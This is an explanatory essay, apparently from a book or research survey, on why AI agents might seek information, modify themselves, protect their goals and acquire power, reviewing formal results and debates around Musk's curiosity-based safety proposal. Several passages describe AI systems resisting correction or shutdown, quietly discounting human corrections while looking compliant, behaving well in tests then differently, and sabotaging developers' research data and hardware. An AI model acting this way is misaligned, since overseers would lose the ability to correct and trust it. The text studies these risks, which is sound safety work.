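In machine learning, curiosity is usually a training aid. In a game where the only reward lies behind the last of twenty doors, an agent that acts at random may never find it, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a bonus:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus,

where β sets how much the bonus counts. Bachman (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, trained neural networks to gather information and found that simple bonuses related to information gain also improved their performance on specific tasks. Bachman traces the idea back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

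The two coins correspond to two bonuses that developers can choose between. One bonus rewards an agent for observations it failed to predict. It is easy to calculate, but the agent may stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The other bonus rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, which avoids the problem but is harder to calculate. In either case, the pressure to explore comes from the developers, who chose the bonus, and from training, which may turn exploration into a lasting habit.

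*Empowerment* is a different kind of inner reward. It measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment = max I(*Z*; *S*).

*Z* is the agent's next sequence of actions and *S* is the state that results. I(*Z*; *S*), their mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. "Max" means that we use whichever action probabilities make this number largest. A robot in a corridor that can enter any of eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone locks four of the doors, its empowerment falls to 2 bits, and a key would bring it back to 3. A switched-off robot has none. Empowerment is therefore one way to measure power, the range of outcomes an agent can bring about.

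Curiosity and empowerment can favor different actions. Looking through a telescope gives an astronomer information about distant stars but no control over them. Getting the key to a room she already knows gives her more control without teaching her anything new.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the two are nevertheless closely linked in a universal learner, one that eventually does as well as possible in any computable environment. Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of such an agent, which considers every computable environment and needs infinite computing power. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi derive an equation of this form:

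variational empowerment = empowerment − D,

where D measures how far the agent's current policy is from the best one. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that a universal learner will seek power even when power brings no immediate reward, because it wants to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open.

The equation doesn't establish that conclusion. Learning removes D, but it doesn't necessarily increase the empowerment term, which depends on where the agent is and what it can do there. If the best policy is to sit in a locked room, an agent that has learned to sit there has reduced D to zero and still has almost no power. The paper has no experiments that might support the conclusion either.

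A simpler argument links curiosity to power indirectly. An information-seeking agent chooses the most informative experiment available to it. More instruments, more computing power and fewer access restrictions can add to its options but not remove any, so its best option can't get worse. Power is therefore an instrumental goal for this agent, as it is for the grain forecaster, and making knowledge the final goal doesn't remove the pressure to acquire resources.

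### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that curiosity could make AI safe. When he presented his company xAI that July, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He explained that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (CMSWire). He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

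Musk gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know what becomes of humanity, so it will want humanity to continue. If it wiped people out, he said, it would free only enough material to make a tiny fraction more near-identical robots, and it would lose everything it could have learned from us. Musk presented this as a matter of probabilities and said trying was better than not trying.

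The formal results support part of this. People are hard to replace, so an information-seeker that destroyed them would lose a source of knowledge, as it would by walking into a trap. If it expected to learn from people for a long time and had no good substitute, it would have a reason to keep some of them alive.

An information-seeking system would have no similar reason to leave people free. Suppose it wants to know why some farmers sow early. The cause is either irrigation or credit, with equal odds, and every farm that has one also has the other. Both hypotheses predict what the system already sees, so watching the farmers yields 0 bits. If the system cuts off the water to some of them, their next sowing settles the question and yields 1 bit. Bringing water to farms that have neither would settle it too. But closing a valve is quicker than digging a canal, which leaves more time for other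 experiments, and the formula doesn't count the farmers' losses.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) makes this objection by pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Alexander suggests that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest might be more efficient. The AI might also lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. The coin example shows the same pattern, since information about any one subject runs out.

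Musk's comparison with rocks leaves out most of the alternatives. Patel suggested that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little. But the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another.

Much also depends on what "curious" means. If it means seeking surprise, the AI would prefer a random number generator to humanity, because the generator's output is harder to predict. If it means being certain about everything that exists, the AI would gain by making the world simpler. For example, thezvi observes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Astral Codex Ten adds that rewarding curious-looking behaviour could produce any of these goals,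 and good behaviour in training wouldn't reveal which. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that instilling the right kind of curiosity is about as hard as instilling good values directly.

Musk emphasizes truth, but accurate beliefs don't determine what an agent wants. Patel gave the example of physicists who sought the truth in their own field while working for the Nazi or Soviet governments. Musk may still be right that forcing an AI to hold contradictory beliefs could make it dangerous.

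Musk also doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel it would be "foolish to assume" that people could control an intelligence a million times greater than their own, and he pointed to the protected zones that humans have set aside for chimpanzees. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, he compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observed from a distance, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese edition of the conversation. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports his view that such an AI might have little interest in ruling people. On another occasion, he used the comparison as a warning. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he describes even the jungles where other primates live as something like big cages, and calls this one possible outcome for humanity.

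His own reasoning also includes some of the pressures that worry safety researchers. He told Patel that an AI can't understand the universe if it doesn't exist, so it should want to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and how long that intelligence lasts. This argument derives the instrumental goals of self-preservation and growth from curiosity. An AI that reasoned this way would count being switched off as a loss of knowledge. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten recommends building AI that follows orders first. Its owner could then order it to be curious and still tell it to stop if it began to dissect people.

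## Would a capable system choose to modify itself?

A system can modify its abilities, by changing its code, weights, memory or tools, or it can modify the goal it uses them for. The argument for self-modification implies that a system will be pushed to improve its abilities and to resist new goals, because it judges both kinds of change by the goal it has now. The grain forecaster has a reason to adopt a better statistical method, but it also has a reason to refuse the goal of pleasing the minister, since a forecaster with that goal would skew its figures.

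*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also separates two drives that Omohundro described, the drive to be efficient and the drive to protect the goal. Whether an agent would have both depends on how it values its future.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this reasoning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At every step in their model, an agent acts on the world and can choose any policy or utility function for its next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and counts for γ (gamma) times as much as the step before. If γ is 0.9, a future with a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

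The value of an action *a* always has the same form:

Q(*a*) = expected value of [utility of this step + γ × value of all later steps].

Agents can fill in this formula in different ways:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, and expects to keep its present policy whatever change it makes.
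- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but expects its future self to follow whatever policy the change produces.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If each step is a game and a win is worth 1, a program that wins 60% of its games expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points over ten games. After the command, good and bad moves would have the same utility, and the program might win 1% of its games.

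| Chess program | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value of sending the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Sends the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.1 | Leaves its goal alone |

Each agent has its own theorem. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a goal that is always satisfied is optimal in every situation, because no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The agent then only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old goal. In the worst case, its only aim is to survive in this state, which could make it hard to stop. But it might not resist being switched off if its new goal also counts that outcome as perfect.

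The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It has no reason to modify itself and no reason to avoid doing so, so it may harm itself by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer has modified itself in this sense.

The theorem about the realistic agent supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy is optimal according to its first utility function, then every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal according to that function.

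1. Suppose that the agent's current policy is optimal by the original utility function.
2. The agent considers a successor policy that would act worse, by the same function, after at least one observation that could occur.
3. That observation has some probability, so adopting the successor has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy.
4. An optimal policy doesn't choose an option of lower value, so the agent rejects the successor. The same reasoning then applies at the next step.

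The agent may still accept changes that leave its choices equally good, such as code that does the same work faster. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. It also doesn't rule out the chess program hacking the software that reports its game results, which would corrupt the utility function's input without changing the function itself.

An agent that protects its goal will do so even when the goal is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct it, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that such an agent will treat the people who enforce its goal as another part of the world to shape. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its model contains nobody who could change the agent's goal from outside. The conclusion also requires that the agent foresee the correction and have a way to prevent it at an acceptable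 loss.

Goal protection can work against learning. If designers build a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want, the agent will prefer to freeze its current function. Designers may also make an agent occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These actions usually lower its expected utility, so it may modify itself to stop taking them.

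Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality biases it toward preserving them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. If the forecaster swaps its goal of accuracy for speed at noon, accuracy is no longer its goal after that, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

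This argument is weakest at the moment of the swap, because the forecaster still wants accuracy when it decides, and swapping goals is a poor way to get it. An agent that compares all its options by expected utility, including changing its goal, will therefore decline to swap. But designers may be able to build agents that compare their options differently. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a goal so that the agent plans as if approved updates to the goal would never take effect, and therefore gains nothing by blocking them.

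### The Gödel machine

A realistic agent has to know what a change to itself would do before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this requirement in its strictest form, describing a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The program begins with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its code includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own software, its surroundings, the time that each instruction takes, and its utility function *u*. While the solver works, the searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for one of them, that

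*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching).

Once it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Like Everitt's realistic agent, the machine evaluates the new code with its current utility function.

Schmidhuber proves that these changes are *globally optimal*, meaning that the machine never takes a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one. This follows because the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing to search, already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A rewrite that isn't worth making now will therefore fail the test. The result holds only relative to the axioms, which must be consistent.

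Some proofs are easy because the machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either exactly. If a rewrite takes a second and doubles the speed of a routine that will run for years, a short proof may be enough.

Most improvements that matter to the forecaster are harder to prove. To prove that a new rainfall model will improve its forecasts, it needs axioms about how weather affects crops and how farmers respond. If those axioms are wrong, the proof doesn't show that the model will help in the real world. Gödel's theorem also shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. The machine must therefore ignore some changes that would help, even with unlimited computing power.

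The search also takes time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof if the system checks all proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that generate proofs, and he shows that this is as fast as possible up to a constant factor. That constant can be enormous. If the language has 10 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the search could be slower by a factor of 10²⁰ and still meet the guarantee.

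A system that required proof would therefore rarely change itself. Existing agents that rewrite their own code instead test their changes on benchmarks, which lets them improve much faster but also make mistakes.

### What can go wrong for imperfect agents

A perfect optimiser gains nothing by modifying itself. In Everitt's model, the realistic agent's first policy is already the best possible, so a new one can't improve on it. Real systems forget things, run out of time and overlook good options, and better code or more memory could repair these faults. Only flawed agents are therefore under pressure to modify themselves, but the same flaws affect how they judge a proposed change.

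Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how much harm this can do. They first consider an agent that knows the right goal and has accurate beliefs, but doesn't always choose the best action. At the start, its choice is worth at most ε (epsilon) less than the best one. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, its expected shortfall from then on can be as large as

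min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* lowers the agent's value at the start by only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. The agent may accept the loss if this amount is no more than ε, so a distant loss can be very large. The second term is the value of a perfect future, which is the most the agent can lose.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum of 10, the possible shortfall grows from 0.1 at step 1 to about 0.29 at step 11 and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it reaches 10, so the agent may have turned itself into something that achieves nothing. An agent with the same flaw that couldn't modify itself would stay within 0.1 of the best. The decline is slower for a more patient agent. If γ is 0.99 and the initial error is again 1% of the maximum, total failure becomes possible only at step 460.

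Tětek and colleagues also examine agents that choose perfectly but have a flaw in their knowledge. The table gives the largest possible loss for each flaw.

| Flaw | Largest loss | Example | Grows with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.1 at first, 10 out of 10 by step 45 | Yes |
| Goal wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 out of 10 | No |
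| Predictions wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: about 1.7 out of 10 | No |
| Too little weight on the future | about (2γ\*^*k* − 1)/(1 − γ\*) | γ = 0.9, γ\* = 0.99: about 87 out of 100 | No |

In the last row, γ\* is the correct discount factor and *k* is the number of steps after which the agent's own weight on the future has halved. This loss is fixed but very large, because an impatient agent will give up large benefits later for small ones now. The ability to self-modify doesn't increase this loss, because an agent that chooses perfectly won't adopt a successor it judges to be worse, so its errors don't build up.

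These worst cases don't show that a typical agent would decay this way. In the model, the agent can make any change at every step, and people can't correct it. The decline also matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. If γ = 0.9 captured what the designers wanted, the total loss measured from the start would never exceed ε. But designers often discount the future because long-range planning is too hard to compute, and in that case the decline is a real loss to them.

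### When improvement damages learning

A change can also raise a system's score now but leave it less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that accept any change the evidence suggests will help immediately.

Suppose the forecaster has records of 20 harvests, each marked good or bad, and wants to predict the next one from April rainfall. It begins with a simple rule that the harvest is good if rainfall is above some threshold, but this gets a few years wrong. It then tries a more flexible rule with two thresholds, which matches the records better, and keeps adding thresholds. With 19 of them, it can match any pattern of 20 good and bad years, provided that no two years had the same rainfall. It could do so even if someone had marked the years by tossing a coin, so a perfect match is no longer evidence that the rule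 will predict the next harvest.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension* of a set of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules with up to *d* thresholds have a VC dimension of *d* + 1. A set of rules is *learnable* in the standard sense if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a rule close to the best in the set, whatever process generates the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if

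VC(all the rules it could reach by modifying itself) ≤ *K*, for some finite *K*.

The condition applies to all reachable rules taken together. Limiting each version of the system isn't enough, because the versions could keep growing forever.

A system that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they learn useful patterns from real ones. The proof that a system will push itself past the limit also depends on a strong assumption, that its utility function rewards flexibility for its own sake. And the theorems cover only examples drawn from one unchanging source, whereas harvests change with the climate. Still, the danger in the rainfall example is familiar, and a coding agent that edits its program until a fixed set of tests passes runs the same risk.

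Wang and colleagues propose two gates for self-modification. A system may adopt a change only if its error on separate validation data falls by a set margin, and only if the new version stays within a family of rules with a preset cap on flexibility. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ (tau), so the changes eventually stop. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can make at most ten changes.

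However, the system may gain by weakening the gates themselves. Someone outside the system has to protect them, or the system must apply the same test to every change to the gates. The inventors of the rule don't claim to have solved this problem.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), describes a system that learns both from success at its task and from human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its score, the system may gradually give them less weight until they have no effect. It would still appear competent and compliant in ordinary tests. Because this would change how the system learns, it looks like a change to its abilities, but it would protect the system's goal as surely as refusing a new one. People who permit changes to abilities but forbid changes to goals might therefore miss it.

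### Would an AI fear its own successor?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI trying to protect its goals has a reason not to improve itself. In his view, an improved AI threatens the original for the same reason that a superhuman AI threatens people, which is that it may be more capable and have different goals. An AI that understood this would hesitate to improve itself until it had solved its own alignment problem and could ensure that its successor shared its goals.

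Salib gives two reasons why copying an AI's goal into its successor may not work. One is that the goal may refer to the AI that holds it. If an AI wants to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same instruction will want to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for metal.

The other is that training often gives an AI a goal that differs from the one its developers wrote down. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the original instruction, the successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The first AI would regard this as a disaster.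 Its real goal is spread across billions of weights, so it can't extract and copy that goal any more easily than people can.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align a successor. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might have different goals, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building specialised systems for gaining power and could never align those systems.

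A short calculation shows how much the objection depends on the circumstances. Let *p* be the probability that an improved version would keep the AI's goal, and let *r* be the probability that something with another goal will replace the AI if it waits. Suppose that a future under another goal is worth nothing to it, and that improving would remove the threat of replacement. The AI then gains by improving itself if

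*p* × (value with improvement) > (1 − *r*) × (value without it).

If the forecaster expects 60 points as it is and 80 with better software, and nothing threatens to replace it, it should improve itself only if *p* is above 75%. If it already expects 98 points out of 100, *p* has to exceed 98%. But an AI whose goal has no upper limit, and that could achieve a hundred times as much by improving itself, would accept any *p* above 1%. Salib's objection is therefore weaker for systems with more ambitious goals, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

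Critics reply that many improvements carry little risk to the goal. An AI could run on faster chips, add memory, look up more facts or attach a separate program for a narrow task. It could make one small change at a time, test the result and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answers that a successor with different goals would resist being replaced by the backup, and that even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. The original AI could avoid the first problem by keeping control of the test and running the new version in isolation. But the new version might still behave well in the test and differently afterwards, as human developers' systems can. This makes large redesigns risky, but it hardly applies to adding memory.

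Another option is for thousands of exact copies of the forecaster to divide up the provinces. If they all want the ministry's published forecast to be accurate, their goals don't conflict. But Salib thinks trained goals will usually refer to the AI itself, which could put copies in conflict, because developers have to reward a system for what it does rather than for what happens anywhere in the world. He adds that large groups can behave in ways that none of their members want. An AI could reduce both risks by giving each copy one task and deleting it afterwards.

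An AI might also replace its tangled network with a design it can understand. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises this possibility and concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Such a design would weaken Salib's point about unreadable goals, though nobody knows whether it could match a trained network.

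Salib's ranking of abilities is also open to doubt. A system could find improvements by trial and error without realizing that its goal was at stake. Salib excludes such systems because they don't reason about their goals, but he accepts that they could be a serious danger. People can also order an AI to work on improvements, as OpenAI does with its research intern, regardless of what the AI would choose.

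The most damaging reply is that rivals won't wait. If the forecaster believes there is a 90% chance that the ministry will replace it with a system that has a different goal, the required *p* falls from 75% to 7.5%. Caution may then be the riskier choice, and when several AIs compete, those that hesitate may fall behind.

Salib responds that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there might be only a few of them at first. He concedes that people would probably keep building more capable systems anyway, and suggests that the AIs might try to stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from a superintelligence, but it would also mean that AIs that declined to improve themselves were deciding what their developers could build.

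## Why would it want more resources, and how much would it take?

An AI needs resources whether it improves itself or only learns more about its subject. Suppose the grain forecaster wants to test 50 rainfall models against the records of 20 harvests, and each test takes one server three hours. All 1,000 tests would take a single server 3,000 hours, or 125 days. If the forecast is due in 30 days, that server can finish testing only 12 of the models. With 25 servers, the forecaster could test all 50 in five days.

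Data, money and access limit it in the same way. The models may need soil measurements that only a private company sells, or farm records that only certain officials are allowed to open. These resources can partly replace one another, since money buys both servers and data. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) also counts technology as a resource, because it converts some resources into others.

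Better methods can also reduce the forecaster's needs. If it finds a way to run each test in half the time, it can do the same work with half the servers. But it has a reason to give back the other half only if it has nothing else worth computing.

This doesn't yet amount to seeking power over people. The forecaster gains power, in the sense of being able to bring about more outcomes, even when it rents servers from a willing supplier. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) includes a more alarming example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. To expect behavior like that, one must also claim that most agents would want far more power than their task seems to need, and that they would take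 it from people.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner and colleagues tried to make the claim about most agents precise. In a small version of their argument, an agent can go left to an end state A, or go right to a junction and then on to B, C or D. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters, and it cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. If we assign rewards to the four end states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right three times in four.

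The proof doesn't need random rewards. It takes any set of rewards and rearranges them.

1. Give the four end states different rewards, with the highest at A. An agent with this goal goes left.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. The highest reward is now at B, so an agent with the new goal goes right.
3. Every goal that favours left has a partner of this kind that favours right, and no two share the same partner. So at least as many arrangements favour right as left.
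4. C and D are left over, which gives right a clear majority. Four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of them favour right.

The paper's conclusion that "most" goals favour an action means that most arrangements, in this sense, favour it. The general theorem applies whenever one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another.

Being switched off resembles A, because a switched-off agent can't go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with most goals would avoid being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of others. Most possible goals in the maze have nothing to do with the game's real scoring, but most still favour staying alive.

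Turner and colleagues also give a formula for power:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here *s* is the agent's present state, R(*s*) is its reward there, V\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward it can collect starting from *s*, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward.

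If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three random numbers. With *n* end states to choose from, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before. Ten options give a power of about 0.91, and a hundred give about 0.99.

This formula counts options the agent doesn't know about. By the same standard, anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a version that counts only what the agent knows how to do, so an agent can gain power by learning even if its environment stays the same. With five end states, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of them, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

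The theorems apply only to perfectly optimal agents in finite environments that the agents can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment where the action that gives less power is the best choice for two-thirds of random goals. That action leads to a position with a power of 2/3, while the other leads to a position with a power of 3/4.

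A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that choices be optimal. It covers a wide range of decision-makers that someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts from this that trained systems will tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. They may not optimise it, because training can instead leave a system with a collection of habits.

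### Agents that gather resources across regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly, in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. Its actions consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of all the regions.

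A *cheap lunch* is a plan that ties up some resources for a while but returns them with a surplus. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Suppose people live in region H and the agent doesn't care what happens there. If a cheap lunch in H would supply the resources for a plan worth more than the best result the agent can get elsewhere without H's resources, then every optimal plan takes resources from H.

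Caring about H a little doesn't change this. If the best and worst states of H differ by D points in the agent's eyes, it will still take resources from H whenever

value elsewhere with H's resources > *u* + D.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe in which each region is a row of digits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which leaves an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in its own region.

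Suppose the agent's region is 000 and H is 101. If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn one 0 to turn another into a 1, so it ends up with a single 1. If it burns all of H, it can make 111. H's resources are therefore worth 2 points to the agent, and it will take them unless it values an undisturbed H at 2 points or more.

Now suppose the agent's region reads 110. Burning one digit from H is enough to turn the last 0 into a 1. The agent gains nothing by either burning or sparing the other two digits, so the model doesn't determine which it will do. The proof that an indifferent agent burns nearly all of H requires at least as many 0s elsewhere as H has digits. How much an agent takes therefore depends on how much of its goal is still undone. A forecaster with an accuracy of 98 out of 100 is close to the 110 case because it has little left to improve, while a system that tries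 to grow as much grain as possible always has more to do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent with an open-ended goal would take resources from Earth as well as space, unless stripping Earth used more than it yielded. They think that exception is unlikely, since a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. This is their reply to writers who expect powerful AI to leave humanity alone because space contains far more resources than Earth does. They also argue that the agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force would, which is reasonable to expect only while the agent isn't much stronger than humanity as a whole.

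This reply relies on an agent that is nearly omniscient and can predict how everyone else will respond. The model doesn't specify how hard people would fight or how likely they would be to win, so whoever applies it has to supply those figures, and they determine the forecast.

### When is one position more powerful than another?

Tarsney assumes less about the agent's world and describes a position by the *lotteries* the agent can choose from there. A lottery is a list of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

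Suppose an AI can influence whether a province plants wheat, rice or maize. With its present budget, it can't push any crop's chance below 25%, so it can give its favourite at most a 50% chance. With a larger budget, it could push each of the other crops down to 10% and raise its favourite to 80%. If its favourite is worth 1, the crop it likes least 0, and the remaining one *m*, the larger budget raises its expected utility from 0.5 + 0.25*m* to 0.8 + 0.1*m*. This is an improvement for every *m* from 0 to 1, so the AI wants the larger budget whichever crop it favours.

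Tarsney calls this relation *interiority*, because the smaller set of lotteries lies inside the larger one, which extends beyond it in every direction. An agent with random goals chooses the larger set with probability 1. Here "random" means that no outcome has an advantage beforehand, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything.

*Inclusion* is a weaker relation, in which the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and more. For example, if a supply of seed helps only wheat, an AI that likes wheat best will want the seed, and one that likes wheat least will have no use for it. If agents break ties at random, an agent with random goals is more likely to accept the seed than to refuse it, but it isn't certain to accept.

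Free information fits inclusion because the agent can always ignore it, which is also the reason behind Good's theorem. Tarsney also counts a better way of thinking as information if it gets more out of the same evidence. Survival fits inclusion too, provided that a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the same result as its own destruction. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, but Tarsney finds this connection more tenuous, since few resources help with every goal.

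An agent may also take risks to gain power. If *m* is 0.4 in the crop example, the larger budget raises the AI's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.84. The AI would therefore try to get the budget even if the attempt had up to about a 28% chance of failing and leaving it with its least favourite crop.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all such choices and predict what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, there might be four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. A "shield" lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

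| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the shield because it wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the boost because it wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome. Predicting which option an AI will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

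The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do about as well as possible whether it was easy or hard to please. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of such power than that of an AI facing strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want. Even an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power may not seek it if its prospects are already good or the attempt would require giving up too much.

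Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. People come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way. The forecaster has no such conflict with a supplier who has spare servers, but it does with an official who wants to cut its budget. Turner and colleagues also leave open when seeking power means disempowering others.

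### Worth having or worth pursuing?

Gallow objects to the step from "power would help" to "the agent will seek power". Being a billionaire would help many people with their goals, but most don't try to become one, because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

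Gallow also studies an agent with random desires. In a one-off choice between any two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. When there are more options or several stages, the agent tends to favour keeping its desires, actions that leave less to chance, and choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources. Self-improvement may even be less likely than the alternatives, because an agent can't easily predict what it will do once it thinks differently.

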